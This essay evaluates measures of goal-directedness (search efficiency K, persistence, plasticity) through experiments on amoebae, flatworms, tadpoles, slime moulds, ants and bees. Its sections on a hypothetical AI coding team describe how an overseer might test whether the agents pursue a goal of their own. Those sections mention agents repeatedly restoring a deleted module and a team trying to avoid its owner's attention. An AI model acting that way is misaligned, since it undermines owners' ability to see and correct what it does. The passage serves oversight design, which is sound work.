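For a crawling amoeba, the operations are the bulges it pushes out about every 15 seconds to pull itself along, and one constraint is the tension at which these bulges stall. Chis-Ciure and Levin put the amoeba's horizon at one step of 0.3 seconds, roughly the time an attractant takes to diffuse across the cell. For a regenerating flatworm, they estimate about 22,000 steps of one second each, based on the six hours its stem cells spend preparing to divide. They admit these horizons are educated guesses.

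*Search efficiency* (K) compares the system with a random walk through the same space:

K = log10 (cost of blind search / actual cost)

The resource measured can be time, energy or anything else the operations use. A system that does no better than blind search has a K of 0. Each additional point means the system uses a tenth as much of the resource, so a system with a K of 3 uses a thousandth as much as blind search.

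Chis-Ciure and Levin add that K values can be summed over the independent stages of a complex search. Summing works only if the savings multiply, as when someone guesses a two-part password and learns nothing until both parts are right. It does not work for tasks done one after another. If two errands each take 100 minutes without a map and 10 minutes with one, the map saves a factor of ten on each errand and a factor of ten overall, so K for the whole trip is 1, not the 2 that summing would give.

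### Checking the amoeba's travel time

Chis-Ciure and Levin calculate K for *Dictyostelium discoideum*, an amoeba that crawls towards a chemical called cyclic AMP. In their example, a cell has to travel 100 micrometres, about ten times its own length. Without a signal, the cell moves randomly, with a diffusion coefficient D that other researchers have measured at 30 to 40 square micrometres a minute. Covering a distance L this way takes roughly L²/D, or 15,000 to 20,000 seconds in this example. Chis-Ciure and Levin take the time with the signal to be about 100 seconds. The guided cell is then 150 to 200 times faster, and K is between 2.18 and 2.30.

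A cell that covered 100 micrometres in 100 seconds would be moving at 60 micrometres a minute, and real cells are much slower. Skoge, Wong and colleagues (2016), in *A Worldwide Competition to Compare the Speed and Chemotactic Accuracy*, raced cells through millimetre-long mazes. The *Dictyostelium* cells averaged 8 micrometres a minute, although several teams had engineered theirs for speed. Mazes may slow cells, but *Chemotactic behavior in a spatial cAMP gradient* gives 10.6 micrometres a minute, and the *Speed of cell* entry in the reference database BioNumbers gives about 10. At 8 to 10.6 micrometres a minute, the trip takes 565 to 750 seconds and K falls to between 1.3 and 1.55, which means the amoeba still beats the random walk, but by a factor of 20 to 35.

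The estimated time for a blind search is uncertain too. Some versions of the formula use L²/2D, which halves it. Chis-Ciure and Levin calculate that this would lower their K to about 1.9 or 2.0, and they conclude that such changes often leave the order of magnitude the same. However, combining the halved estimate with the measured speeds gives a K of only 1.0 to 1.25. Any formula of this kind also assumes a boundary that keeps the cell from wandering off, because the average time a random walker takes to reach a given point on an endless line is infinite.

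### Flatworms in barium

The other calculation concerns an experiment in basal cognition. In *Regenerative Adaptation to Electrochemical Perturbation in Planaria*, Emmons-Bell, Durant and colleagues (2019) put flatworms of the species *Dugesia japonica* in a solution of barium chloride, which blocks many of the channels that carry potassium through cell membranes. They found that barium severely disturbed the voltage across the membranes of the head cells, and that the heads then disintegrated. They kept the worms in fresh barium solution, and the worms grew new heads that had a normal voltage and did not respond to barium.

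Chis-Ciure and Levin report that about 83 per cent of the worms lost their heads within 72 hours. A bud of new tissue appeared after about 15 days, and the new heads were complete by day 37. The new heads tolerated barium, but after adapted worms had spent 30 days in fresh water, barium destroyed their heads again within 24 hours. Blocking the TRPM family of ion channels also removed the tolerance. About 2,700 of 138,026 gene sequences, or 1.98 per cent, differed in activity between the barium-tolerant heads and normal ones.

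In a perturbation test, experimenters disabled part of the machinery that a flatworm's head normally relies on. The worms still produced a working head, with a different pattern of gene activity. This result meets William James's definition of intelligence, reaching the same end by different means, regardless of how it is quantified.

Chis-Ciure and Levin estimate K by supposing that tolerance requires a joint change in ten specific genes out of the 2,700. There are about 5.6 × 10²⁷ ways to choose ten genes from 2,700. A flatworm fragment has about 100,000 stem cells, which divide about every 30 hours. If each cell tried one new combination per division, the worm would need 5.6 × 10²² rounds to try them all, or about 6 × 10²⁷ seconds. The worms took 37 days, or 3.2 × 10⁶ seconds. The ratio is about 2 × 10²¹, so K is about 21.

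Nobody has shown that ten genes are necessary. The table repeats the calculation with other assumptions but keeps the number of cells, the length of a round and the 37 days the same.

| What blind search has to find | Time to try every combination | K |
|---|---|---|
| 10 genes out of all 138,026 sequences | about 2 × 10³⁷ years | 38 |
| 10 genes out of 2,700 (Chis-Ciure and Levin) | about 2 × 10²⁰ years | 21 |
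| 5 genes out of 2,700 | about 41 million years | 8.6 |
| 3 genes out of 2,700 | about 112 years | 3.0 |
| 2 genes out of 2,700 | about 45 days | 0.1 |

The worms behaved identically in every row. If two genes are enough, the worms did barely better than chance, and if one is enough, blind search would finish in a single 30-hour round, much faster than the worms. Chis-Ciure and Levin call their estimate conservative because it ignores many other things a cell could change, but their assumption about the number of genes is not conservative.

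The calculation also assumes that a cell gets no benefit until all ten changes are in place. Suppose each correct change helps a little, and an improvement spreads to the other cells before the next round. In one round, 100,000 cells can try each of the 2,700 genes many times. The cells would then find all ten genes in ten rounds, or 12.5 days, about a third of the time the worms took. Chis-Ciure and Levin could fairly reply that a search that keeps its improvements is no longer blind. But then a K of 21 shows only that the worms did something better than guessing whole combinations, and simple trial and error with feedback might be enough for that.

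K also cannot show that the worms searched at all, because a worm that already had a general response to disturbed voltages would also reach the solution quickly and score high. Chis-Ciure and Levin regard barium as a challenge that flatworms rarely meet in nature, which makes a response specific to barium unlikely but does not rule out a general one.

More recent data also reduce the number of candidate genes. Kapsetaki, Landsberger and Levin (2026), in *Transcriptional Profiling of Planarian Regeneration Habituating to Physiological Stressor*, point out that the 2019 study did not control for regeneration, so some of the 2,700 changes may come from growing a new head. The new study compared 12 worms that had regrown their heads in barium with six intact worms and with six that had regrown from tail pieces in ordinary water. Only 132 genes differed between the barium worms and the intact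 ones, and 42 of these also differed in the worms that had regrown from tails. If the worms had to find ten genes among 132, K would be about 8. This is 13 lower than the earlier estimate, which makes the estimated saving ten trillion times smaller. However, the two studies are not directly comparable, because the first examined heads and the second whole worms, in which changes confined to the head are harder to detect.

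Kapsetaki and colleagues also provide evidence about the search that does not require a null model. If each worm had searched at random among many possible solutions, the 12 worms should have ended up with many different patterns of gene activity. Ten shared one pattern and two shared another, although two worms are too few to be sure the second pattern is distinct. Worms kept alone also arrived at nearly the same patterns as worms kept in groups of 30. This consistency looks like the result of a directed process within each worm, but it fits a built-in response at least as well as a search, and Kapsetaki and colleagues suggest that the response may be intrinsically encoded.

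### What the null model decides

Chis-Ciure and Levin acknowledge that "K is only as good as the null model". They require the random walker to face the same possible moves and costs as the real system, and warn that a walker at a disadvantage makes the system look too intelligent. In their example of a small circuit of brain cells, the right walker is unclear because blind search could mean trying random connection strengths, random firing rates or random sequences of signals, each of which would give a different K. They consider it a strength of K that researchers must state such choices openly.

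Stating the choice does not show which option is right, and the problem space helps less than one might expect. For the flatworm, Chis-Ciure and Levin first describe the states as densities of cell types and voltages along the body, but their calculation counts combinations of genes instead. Both descriptions are reasonable, but only the second produces a K of 21.

The scores of the ball in the bowl also depend on the null model. A ball that rolls straight to the bottom makes only good moves along the shortest path. Compared with something that could move in any direction, it has a persistence and a plasticity of 1, which puts it ahead of both the bacteria and the person. But an observer might treat gravity as part of the surroundings, like the edge of a grid. Every possible move then leads downwards, so persistence is undefined, and K is 0 because blind search would take the same path. The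 observer has to decide beforehand whether gravity is part of the pursuit or part of the surroundings, because the formulas do not determine this. Babcock and McShea, who count gravity as a field that guides a falling rock, would decide differently from most people.

Economists compare markets with simulated traders who bid at random. In AI research, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) similarly compares a system's choices with random ones.

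### Measuring a coding team

Suppose the owner of the team of AI agents wants to know whether the team is pursuing the goal of making all the tests pass. The numbers here are invented. Of the team's last 100 edits, 70 reduced the number of failing tests. To estimate the chance rate, the owner applies random edits to copies of the code, and 40 per cent of those edits also reduce the number of failing tests. Persistence is (0.7 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4), or 0.5.

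Random edits are a weak standard for competent programmers, because good code tends to pass tests whatever its purpose. The owner could instead compare the team's edits with those of similar agents working separately on unrelated tasks. If 60 per cent of those agents' edits reduced the number of failing tests, the team's persistence would be 0.25, and if 70 per cent did, it would be 0. This comparison is a better test of whether the team has a goal of its own, because it removes the effect of ordinary competence.

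To measure plasticity, the owner could break copies of the code to different degrees. If the team needs 20 edits to fix 10 failing tests, 40 to fix 20 and 60 to fix 30, the slope is 2 edits per test and plasticity is the inverse, 0.5. But one edit sometimes fixes several tests, so the slope could fall below 1 and plasticity could rise above its supposed maximum of 1. To prevent this, the owner would have to measure the starting distance as the smallest number of edits that could repair the code, and that number is often unknown.

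K would vary even more. Suppose the team repairs the code in 50 edits. K is 2 if the blind searcher chooses randomly among plausible edits and would need 5,000 of them, but 11 if it types random characters and would need 5 × 10¹² attempts.

The measures also assume that the observer knows the goal. An owner who starts with only the log could test hundreds of candidate goals, such as shorter files, fewer warnings or the survival of a certain module, and a few would score well by chance. The owner can guard against this by picking a candidate from older logs and then measuring persistence on newer ones. Lee and McShea's measures also require the goal to stay fixed, and they cannot handle avoidance, as when a rabbit runs from a fox. An owner would need a different measure to detect that a team was trying to avoid the owner's attention.

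The most serious limitation for collectives is that Lee and McShea treat every path as independent. They point out that even their bacteria may have influenced one another, which the measures cannot account for. Members of a team respond to one another all the time. If one well-chosen plan leads to 30 good edits in a row, those edits are much weaker evidence than 30 separate decisions would be.

Interaction between agents can also hide a goal. Suppose one agent keeps deleting the old module and another keeps restoring it. Half of these edits are good moves towards keeping the module, so if random edits would also be good moves half the time, persistence is 0. If the owner instead counts each deletion as one trial and checks whether the module is back a day later, the team succeeds every time. The second method is better for a distributed system because it measures what the whole system does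 after a disturbance. It requires the right time scale and records of many separate recoveries.

Neither of these approaches sets a score above which a team counts as an agent. Lee and McShea deliberately leave the threshold open, and Chis-Ciure and Levin treat intelligence as a matter of degree. A persistence of 0.5 also doesn't show whether the goal is the team's own.

To find that out, the owner could compare the same team under different conditions, one of several uses Lee and McShea propose for their measures. The owner could measure persistence with and without the line about tests in the shared prompt, and then without each agent in turn. A fall from 0.5 to 0 would show that the pursuit depended on what the owner had removed.

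## Experiments that disturb organisms without brains

A perturbation test changes part of a system to see how it responds, as when an owner removes a line from a coding team's shared prompt. Biologists have run many such tests on organisms that cannot report what they want. Some tests change the route to the supposed goal, the available options or the organism's past experience. A few change the goal itself, and these are the most informative because in the others the observer has to infer the goal from where the system ends up.

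Slime moulds and the pond-dwelling *Stentor* are single cells, so they have no brains. Tadpoles and flatworms have brains, but the experiments on them concern how tissue builds a face or a head, not how the animal behaves.

### Changing the route

The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* can spread over several square metres. In *Mathematical modeling for a primitive form of habituation in an amoeba*, Nishi, Tero and colleagues (2026) explain that its jelly-like outer layer contracts rhythmically and pumps fluid through a network of veins. Local differences in the timing and force of the contractions push fluid towards the advancing edge. No region directs the rest, so the mould is a distributed system even though it is one cell.

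In 2000, Toshiyuki Nakagaki and colleagues tested the mould in a maze with oat flakes, its preferred food, at two exits. *Learning in the Single-Cell Organism Physarum polycephalum* describes how the cell withdrew from the dead ends and detours until only the shortest connection between the exits remained. In 2010, Atsushi Tero and colleagues set the mould a harder problem by laying out 36 pieces of food in the pattern of cities around Tokyo. The mould connected them with a network comparable to the region's railways in total length, efficiency and resistance to broken links.

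Simple local rules reproduce both results. For a vein of radius R and length L, the flow of fluid is

Q = πR⁴(p₁ − p₂) / 8μL

where p₁ and p₂ are the pressures at its two ends and μ is the fluid's viscosity. Suppose two equally wide veins connect the same two pieces of food, and one is twice as long as the other. The shorter vein carries twice the flow. The models add one rule, which is that veins widen when they carry a lot of fluid and shrink when they carry little. Because flow depends on the fourth power of the radius, a vein that becomes 10 per cent wider carries 46 per cent more fluid, which widens it further. The longer vein withers, and so do dead ends, which lead nowhere. No part of the cell compares the two lengths.

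This explanation shows that the mould doesn't need a map of the maze or a plan for crossing it, but the mould could still have a goal. A torpedo also steers by a simple rule, and every distributed system has to work through local rules. The explanation does cast doubt on whether the goal is the shortest path, since a short path may be a side effect of feeding in two places at once. An experimenter could test this by starting with a long vein that is much wider than the short one. If veins widen steeply enough with flow, the rule preserves the long vein, whereas a system that corrected itself towards the shortest path would switch to the short one. The maze was also a mild disturbance, because its walls didn't move. Cutting the surviving vein would be a better test of persistence.

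Experiments on tadpoles start with a body that has already developed abnormally. In 2012, Laura Vandenberg and colleagues interfered with a proton pump in embryos of the frog *Xenopus laevis*, which gave the tadpoles a wide range of facial defects. Some of these faces later became normal. In *Adaptive correction of craniofacial defects in pre-metamorphic Xenopus laevis tadpoles* (2019), Pinet, Deolankar and colleagues damaged faces in four other ways and stained the cartilage of 15 to 33 tadpoles per group at each stage. The early stage in the table is about when tadpoles begin to feed, and the late stage is still before metamorphosis.

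| Treatment of the embryo | What was counted | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thioridazine, which blocks dopamine receptors | Severely malformed cartilage | over 60% | 13% |
| Ethanol | Severely malformed cartilage | 24% | 12% |
| An injected molecule that hinders cartilage formation | Any malformed cartilage | about 80% | 43% |
| ICI 118,551, which acts on adrenaline receptors | Severely malformed or missing cartilage | 90–98% | 90–98% |

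No more than 10 per cent of untreated tadpoles had moderate or severe malformations at any stage. Staining kills the animal, so the early and late groups contained different tadpoles, and the figures could have improved because the worst cases died. But Pinet and colleagues also followed individual tadpoles, and most of the thioridazine tadpoles with misshapen eyes early on matched the untreated ones later. In the thioridazine group, the average nostril angle differed from normal by more than 10 degrees at first and less than 3 degrees later.

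The repair has limits. A tadpole with two misshapen eyes sometimes corrected only one. Pinet and colleagues concluded from the fourth treatment that tadpoles can reshape cartilage but cannot replace missing cartilage. Jones, Fonticella and McLaughlin (2025), in *Identification and Characterization of Static Craniofacial Defects in Pre-Metamorphic Xenopus laevis Tadpoles*, found that repair can also fail when the cartilage is present. Faces made abnormal by the drug ivermectin stayed abnormal or got worse. One lower-jaw cartilage became more misplaced in every ivermectin tadpole, while thioridazine tadpoles in the same study largely recovered.

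The ivermectin result may mean that the tadpoles lost the means of repair, or that their tissue now corrects itself towards a different face. The second explanation is plausible because ivermectin opens chloride channels, which can change the voltage across cell membranes. According to *Physiological controls of large‐scale patterning in planarian regeneration*, the same drug can give flatworms a second head when the chloride level in the surrounding water makes the inside of their cells less negative. The tadpole's face would fail to recover under either explanation, so an experimenter would have to disturb the ivermectin face again and see whether it returned to the same abnormal shape.

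### Changing the options

An observer may hope to learn how a goal-directed system ranks the available means. Tanya Latty and Madeleine Beekman offered slime moulds foods that differed in quality and in exposure to light, which the moulds avoid, to test whether their ranking was stable. The preferences were consistent, in that a mould that preferred A to B and B to C also preferred A to C. But adding a third, inferior food made the moulds more likely to choose one of the original two.

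This violates a condition that economists call *independence from irrelevant alternatives*. For example, someone who prefers tea to coffee should not switch to coffee because the café also sells bad lemonade. *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* points out that human choices also violate this condition, while some ant colonies avoid doing so in certain situations. It also identifies positive feedback as the main mechanism of collective choice. In a slime mould, more flow to one food could widen the veins that lead there, which would increase the flow further. A third food takes some of the early flow, which could change which of the other two ends up with more.

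The mould still finds food, so the result is consistent with its having a goal, but it is evidence against describing that goal as a fixed value for each option. An observer who inferred a mould's values from its choices between two foods would be bad at predicting its choices among three. The same could happen with a group of software agents whose choices reinforce one another, so an overseer who infers a group's priorities should vary which options are available as well as their order.

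A brainless organism can still use evidence about its options sensibly. Reid, MacDonald and colleagues (2016), in *Decision-making without a brain*, gave slime moulds a version of the two-armed bandit problem, in which a player learns by repeated trials which of two slot machines pays better. The moulds compared the two options and combined information from repeated samples.

### Changing experience

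*Habituation* is a weakening response to a repeated stimulus. It counts as a simple form of learning only if the decline is not due to fatigue or dulled senses. In experiments that Romain Boisseau and colleagues published in 2016, slime moulds crossed a bridge of agar jelly to reach food once a day for nine days. On some days the bridge contained quinine, a bitter substance that slows them down. Nishi and colleagues give the sizes of the three groups as 68, 82 and 100.

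Moulds that met quinine day after day crossed it faster and faster. After two days of plain bridges, quinine slowed them again, a standard sign of habituation called spontaneous recovery. Experience with quinine did not change their speed on a plain bridge, so they had not simply become faster. *Thoughts from the forest floor*, a review of research on slime mould cognition, reports that moulds habituated to either quinine or caffeine still avoided the other, whereas general fatigue would have weakened both responses. According to the same review, a later study found that habituation persisted when a trained mould fused with a genetically identical one.

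At least one other study, *Relation between learning process and morphology of transport tube network*, confirmed habituation to quinine after four days of training. It also found that the veins usually formed a branching tree on the first day and a mesh after repeated training. It is not clear what stores the habit, but earlier experiments had shown that moulds absorb and retain the repellent, and that this is closely involved in habituation.

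A model by Nishi and colleagues suggests that such a habit could arise from a simple mechanism. The model has two pressures, one at the front of the mould and one at the rear, and the tip advances at a speed proportional to the rear pressure minus the front pressure. Quinine changes the chemistry at the front, which pushes back against the tip. The chemical responsible gradually spreads to the rear, where it pushes the mould forward. The two pressures are the model's only memory from one day to the next. The model reproduced the decline, the recovery and the unchanged speed on plain bridges, with a typical error of about 0.9 hours. Because Nishi and colleagues fitted its parameters to the same nine-day records, this shows only that moulds could work this way.

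The evidence for habituation in *Stentor* is older. This trumpet-shaped cell contracts when something jolts it, and after enough jolts of the same strength it stops responding. This habituation depends on changes in the calcium inside the cell. A smooth average can hide what the members of a group are doing. The average response of a *Stentor* population falls gradually, but Rajan and colleagues found in 2023 that each cell switches abruptly from responding to mostly ignoring the jolts, and that different cells switch at different times.

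Claims that single cells learn to associate one stimulus with another are more controversial. For example, experimenters have reported using electric shocks to train *Paramecium*, another single-celled swimmer, to tell light from dark. In a 2021 review, Loy and colleagues noted limited and failed replications of learning in single cells. The evidence for habituation in slime moulds is stronger because the groups were large, the caffeine control ruled out fatigue and a later study obtained the same result.

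Even so, we learn little about goals from habituation. The mould crossed the bridge to reach food throughout the experiment, and only its response to the obstacle changed. The finding is mainly useful for designing tests. If an overseer disturbs a collective in the same way every day, the response may fade even if the goal persists. The overseer should therefore sometimes use a new disturbance or a copy of the system that has not been exposed to the old one.

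### Rewriting the target

Flatworm cells exchange charged particles through *gap junctions*, small channels between adjoining cells. Oviedo and colleagues reported in *Long-range neural and gap junction protein-mediated cues control polarity during planarian regeneration* (2010) that disrupting the signals that pass through these channels can make a worm grow a second head where its tail should be. The new head contained a brain, and the worms grew two heads again in later rounds of regeneration without further treatment.

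Pirotte (2011) adds in *Short and long range signalling during brain regeneration* that fragments that kept their original head regenerated normally in octanol, which blocks gap junctions. Cutting the worm's nerve cords had the same effect as octanol, which suggests that the signal from the head travels along the cords. A piece from the middle of a flatworm has nerve cords but no brain, so it fits the definition of basal cognition only loosely.

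In *Long-Term, Stochastic Editing of Regenerative Anatomy via Targeting Endogenous Bioelectric Gradients* (2017), Durant, Morokuma and colleagues examined the worms on which octanol seemed to have failed. They cut the heads and tails off genetically identical worms of the species *Dugesia japonica* and kept the middle pieces in octanol for three days, then in spring water. After three weeks, about 25 per cent of nearly 600 worms had two heads, 72 per cent looked normal and the rest had no eyes. Durant and colleagues then took the normal-looking worms, which experimenters would usually assume the treatment had missed, and cut them again in plain water. Octanol leaves the tissue within a day, and some of these second cuts came eight weeks after the first. Nearly a quarter of the recut worms grew two heads, which untreated pieces of this size never do.

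| Worms that were cut | Treatment after the cut | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal-looking after octanol | Water | 155 | 23% grew two heads |
| Normal-looking after octanol | Octanol again | 439 | 24.5% grew two heads |
| Normal-looking after octanol | SCH-28080, a drug that changes membrane voltage | 100 | 1% grew two heads |
| Two-headed | Water | 100 | 100% grew two heads |
| Two-headed | The solvent for SCH-28080, without the drug | 102 | 100% grew two heads |
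| Two-headed | SCH-28080 | 102 | 34% grew one head |

When cut again, about a quarter of the worms that had looked normal after octanol treatment grew two heads and the rest grew one, although summaries of this work sometimes imply that all of them had a hidden plan for two heads. Durant and colleagues found about the same proportion of two-headed worms in later rounds of cutting. If octanol had changed only a quarter of these worms, the second cut would have exposed all the changed worms, and the others would have regenerated normally from then on. Two neighbouring pieces of a single worm could also turn out differently after octanol. The treatment seems to have replaced a reliable target with an unreliable one that produces two heads about one time in four.

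The normal-looking worms are better evidence of a stored target than the two-headed ones, even though the two-headed ones are more consistent. A two-headed worm also has two pharynxes, the tubes through which flatworms feed, and both remain in the middle piece after the heads are cut off, so its visible anatomy might be enough to guide the growth of two new heads. Durant and colleagues found no such clue in the normal-looking worms, which matched untreated ones in the distribution of dividing stem cells and in tests of several genes that mark head or tail tissue.

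They did find an electrical difference. In an untreated worm, cells near the head are *depolarised* compared with those in the tail, meaning their insides are less negative. A voltage-sensitive dye revealed a second depolarised region near the tail of normal-looking worms that later grew two heads. If this pattern guides regeneration, changing it should change how many heads grow. After treatment with SCH-28080, a drug that makes the inside of cells more negative, some worms went back to growing one head. The drug also suppresses head growth, which could explain a single round of one-headed regeneration. But these worms stayed one-headed through at least four further cuts, which temporary suppression would not explain.

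Experimenters can also change the outcome after regeneration has begun. In the 2017 study, ten pieces spent two days in water, long enough for a tail gene to become active at the rear wound, and then three days in octanol. The gene's activity was no longer visible in three pieces and was reduced in three more. Durant, Bischof and colleagues (2019), in *The Role of Early Bioelectric Signals*, intervened earlier, depolarising the injured tissue for only the first three hours after the cut. This altered gene activity by the sixth hour and led to worms with two heads.

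The evidence that the target changed is stronger than the evidence that voltage alone stores it. The dye reaches at most about 50 micrometres into the worm, so it shows only the outermost cells. The reported voltage comparison also covers only the normal-looking worms that later grew two heads, so it does not establish whether the voltage pattern could have predicted which worms would grow two heads and which would grow one. *Physiological controls of large‐scale patterning in planarian regeneration* reports that drugs acting on several neurotransmitters can also produce two-headed worms.

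A chemical gradient seems to carry some of the same information. In *A comparative analysis of planarian regeneration specificity*, Cleland and colleagues studied *Girardia sinensis*, a flatworm whose pieces often grow two heads when they are cut very short. The activity of the Wnt signalling system increases from head to tail. When the researchers weakened this gradient with a drug before cutting the worms and removed the drug afterwards, more pieces grew two heads. One reviewer objected that the drug probably blocks every Wnt signal, including those outside the gradient. The voltage and Wnt explanations may be compatible, since Durant and colleagues suggest that voltage acts on the genes that build a head.

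The effect of octanol also depends on the species. Pirotte repeated the treatment in another laboratory and obtained two-headed *D. japonica*, but no two-headed *Schmidtea mediterranea* or *Girardia tigrina* at similar concentrations. *Gap Junctional Blockade Stochastically Induces Different Species-Specific Head Anatomies* reports that octanol led a fourth species to grow heads shaped like those of other flatworm species. Pirotte's result supports the first step, in which octanol produces a second head. The evidence for a hidden target comes from the recutting experiments in the 2017 study.

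Deer antlers may offer a similar case in a very different animal. Levin describes how a wound to a branched antler can lead to an extra point in the same place in later years. The deer sheds the wounded antler before the new one grows, so something in the remaining tissue must have stored the injury's location.

In both cases, unlike in the maze and tadpole experiments, the change is invisible while the system is at rest and appears only when it has to rebuild something. When two worms with the same genes and the same visible anatomy regenerate differently in the same water, something inside them must differ, and it must affect what they correct themselves towards. A face returning to normal doesn't require that conclusion, because an observer can say that normal is simply where faces end up.

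Even this does not show that the worm remembers or wants anything. If someone presses a second hollow into the bowl while the ball is resting in the first, nothing looks different until the next push, after which the ball may settle in the new hollow. Durant and colleagues compare the worm's circuit to a switch with two stable positions, and an ordinary light switch also stays where somebody puts it. The experiment does help locate the target. The new hollow is a change in the ball's surroundings, but the flatworm piece kept its altered target when it was moved to plain water, which is good evidence that the target belongs to the worm.

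### Using the same test on a collective

An owner could adapt the flatworm experiment to the team of agents that keeps restoring an old module. Blocking one agent's access would show only whether the others compensate. Suppose the owner suspects that the target is stored in a shared task list, which names the module as a part the product needs. In several copies of the project, the owner replaces that entry with a different module, lets the agents work for a day, and then restores the list and the code to their earlier state. Once everything looks normal, the owner deletes both modules and watches which one the agents rebuild.

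If the agents rebuild the old module, they may have been following the list all along, or the entry may never have mattered. To find out which, the owner can delete the modules in other copies while the changed entry is still in place. If the agents rebuild the replacement after the entry has gone, some record of it has survived, perhaps in their private notes. Clearing those notes and deleting the modules again would show whether the notes held that record, much as SCH-28080 tested the role of voltage. Some copies should go through the same interruptions with no change to the list, like the worms that received only the solvent.

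A single trial would not be enough. If a rewritten target produced a visible effect only a quarter of the time, as in the flatworms, testing eleven copies would give about a 96 per cent chance of seeing the effect at least once. Each trial should use a fresh copy, because agents that have already been disturbed may respond differently.

Tests of any collective should follow the same design rule and change both the suspected target and the obstacles. An overseer who changes only the obstacles may learn that the group is hard to stop, but not what would have to change for it to stop.

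## Experiments on ant colonies and honeybee swarms

Experimenters can give a lone ant and her whole colony the same task and compare the results. They cannot do this with a flatworm and one of its cells, because a single cell cannot build a head. *The 2025 motile active matter roadmap* describes the same difficulty with a neuron and a brain, and notes that social animals are different because a lone ant and a team of ants both have to carry food home through tight passages. If the task is a choice, and the colony's preference is consistent but the lone ant's is not, the consistency must come from how the ants interact.

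### Decoy nests

When something destroys a *Temnothorax* colony's nest, the ants have to agree on a new one. Scientific American's *Mindless Collectives Better at Rational Decision-Making Than Brainy Individuals* describes a 2009 experiment in which Susan Edwards and Stephen Pratt used this to make 26 colonies of the acorn ant *T. curvispinosus* choose between two nests. Colonies of this species have 50 to 200 ants. Nest A was dark inside, which suggests thick walls, but its large entrance would be hard to defend. Nest B had a small entrance but was bright inside. The colonies split about equally between them.

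Edwards and Pratt then added a decoy, an inferior third option such as a nest like B but even brighter. Decoys can change the choices of people and slime moulds, but they had no detectable effect on the colonies' choices.

A null result from 26 colonies is weak evidence on its own. If each colony chose once and a decoy raised B's share from 50 to 65 per cent, a standard test against an even split would miss the change about three times in four. Sasaki and Pratt (2011), in *Emergence of group rationality from irrational individuals*, strengthened the case by also testing lone ants. Lone ants switched their preference between two nests depending on their experience of an unattractive decoy, while intact colonies kept the same preference with or without it. The decoy was therefore strong enough to mislead an ant. Biologists already knew that groups can average out random errors, but a decoy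 biases every ant in the same direction, and averaging the ants' opinions would not remove that bias.

The contrast may not hold for all social insects. In *No evidence of a decoy effect in bees*, Armand (2026) gave individual bumblebees a choice between two equally rewarding clusters of artificial flowers, one of which also contained unrewarding flowers. These extra flowers did not change which cluster the bees chose, and a review of earlier research found very little support for decoy effects in bees.

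An ant colony's preferences can resist decoys and still change with experience. Live Science's *Experience Influences Ants' Choices, Study Finds* reports an experiment in which Sasaki made some colonies choose between nests that differed only in entrance size, and others between nests that differed only in brightness. All the colonies then chose between a nest with a small entrance and a darker nest. Among the 26 colonies that had compared entrance sizes, the number that preferred the small entrance rose from 10 to 17. Among the 28 that had compared brightness, the number that preferred the darker nest rose from 16 to 19, an increase that could easily be due to chance.

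### How a colony ranks nests

The choice begins with a minority of active ants, the scouts. A scout that finds a promising nest waits before she starts to recruit, and she waits longer if the nest is poorer. She then leads another ant to the nest in a slow walk called a tandem run. The recruit inspects the nest and may start recruiting too, so a good nest gains visitors faster than a poor one. Once the number of ants at one nest reaches a quorum, the scouts there stop leading others and start carrying the rest of the colony, which is much quicker.

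Scouts may not need to delay recruiting to poorer nests. *A Simple Threshold Rule Is Sufficient to Explain Sophisticated Collective Decision-Making* (Robinson, Franks and colleagues, 2011) models scouts that recruit to any nest above a certain quality and otherwise keep searching. This rule was enough to reproduce the colonies' choices without any comparison between nests. In an experiment described by the University of Bristol, Robinson's team fitted rock ants with tiny radio tags and offered them a poor nest nearby and a good one nine times as far away. The colonies chose the good nest, although very few ants compared the two directly.

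The threshold can also vary from ant to ant. Yamamoto and Hasegawa (2017), in *Response threshold variance as a basis of collective rationality*, found such variation among workers of another species, *Myrmica kotokui*, whose colonies preferred the better of two options. They argue that even if each worker can only accept or reject an option, the colony chooses the best one because more workers accept it.

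A colony can choose the better of two nests even when most of its scouts have no preference between them. In an invented example, 60 per cent of scouts would accept the better nest and 30 per cent would accept the poorer one. Any scout that accepts the poorer nest would also accept the better one, so 30 per cent accept both, 40 per cent accept neither, and only the remaining 30 per cent distinguish between them. If 20 scouts visit each nest, 12 recruit to the better one and 6 to the poorer. If each recruiter brings one more ant, about seven of the 12 newcomers accept the better nest and two of the six accept the poorer. The better nest now has 19 supporters and the poorer has 8, so with a quorum of 15 the colony moves to the better nest.

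This process also explains why colonies resist decoys. A decoy that nearly every scout rejects draws visits away from the other two nests but leaves the ratio of their acceptances at two to one. A lone ant has to visit the nests in turn, and a bad nest can change how she judges the others. Pratt told Scientific American that limited information can help a decision-maker that has little capacity to process it.

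Slime moulds may lack this resistance because nothing checks an increase in flow through a vein, whereas ants that follow a tandem run inspect the nest themselves before adding to the feedback.

The same process can make a colony choose worse than its members. National Geographic describes a test in which *Temnothorax* ants chose between a dark nest and one whose brightness the experimenters could adjust. Colonies did better than lone ants when the nests were hard to tell apart. But when the difference was greatest, lone ants chose the darker nest 90 per cent of the time, while colonies peaked at 80 per cent. A likely reason for the colonies' worse result on the easy choice is that a lone ant that visits both nests is unlikely to miss an obvious difference, while a colony can build up support for the worse nest if scouts happen to find it first.

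A lone ant takes longer to move when two nests are similar than when they are dissimilar, whereas a colony takes less time, according to earlier findings noted in *Nest attributes influence choice accuracy, but not decision latency in acorn ants*. Lone ants also make worse decisions as the number of options grows. Sasaki, Pratt and Kacelnik (2018) note in *Parallel vs. comparative evaluation of alternative options by colonies and individuals* that colonies are less prone to this "choice overload".

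### How a swarm settles between equal sites

Honeybee colonies reproduce by splitting. The old queen leaves with thousands of bees, and the scouts among them look for a new home. A scout that finds a site returns to the swarm and performs a *waggle dance*, which recruits other scouts to that site. In 2012, Thomas Seeley and colleagues reported that scouts also inhibit one another. A scout committed to one site may give a *stop signal*, a head butt with a short buzz, to a bee dancing for another. A bee that receives several stop signals becomes uncommitted again. The swarm chooses a site once a quorum of bees is committed to it.

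Reina, Bose and colleagues (2018), in *Psychophysical Laws and the Superorganism*, use a model of this process. Let x₁ and x₂ be the shares of bees committed to two equally good sites, and let u be the share that is uncommitted. Then

rate of change of x₁ = γu − αx₁ + ρux₁ − βx₁x₂

The four terms stand for bees that discover the site, bees that abandon it, bees that dancers recruit and bees that stop signals remove. The equation for x₂ has the same form. Subtracting it from the first gives the change in the lead of one site over the other:

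rate of change of (x₁ − x₂) = (ρu − α)(x₁ − x₂)

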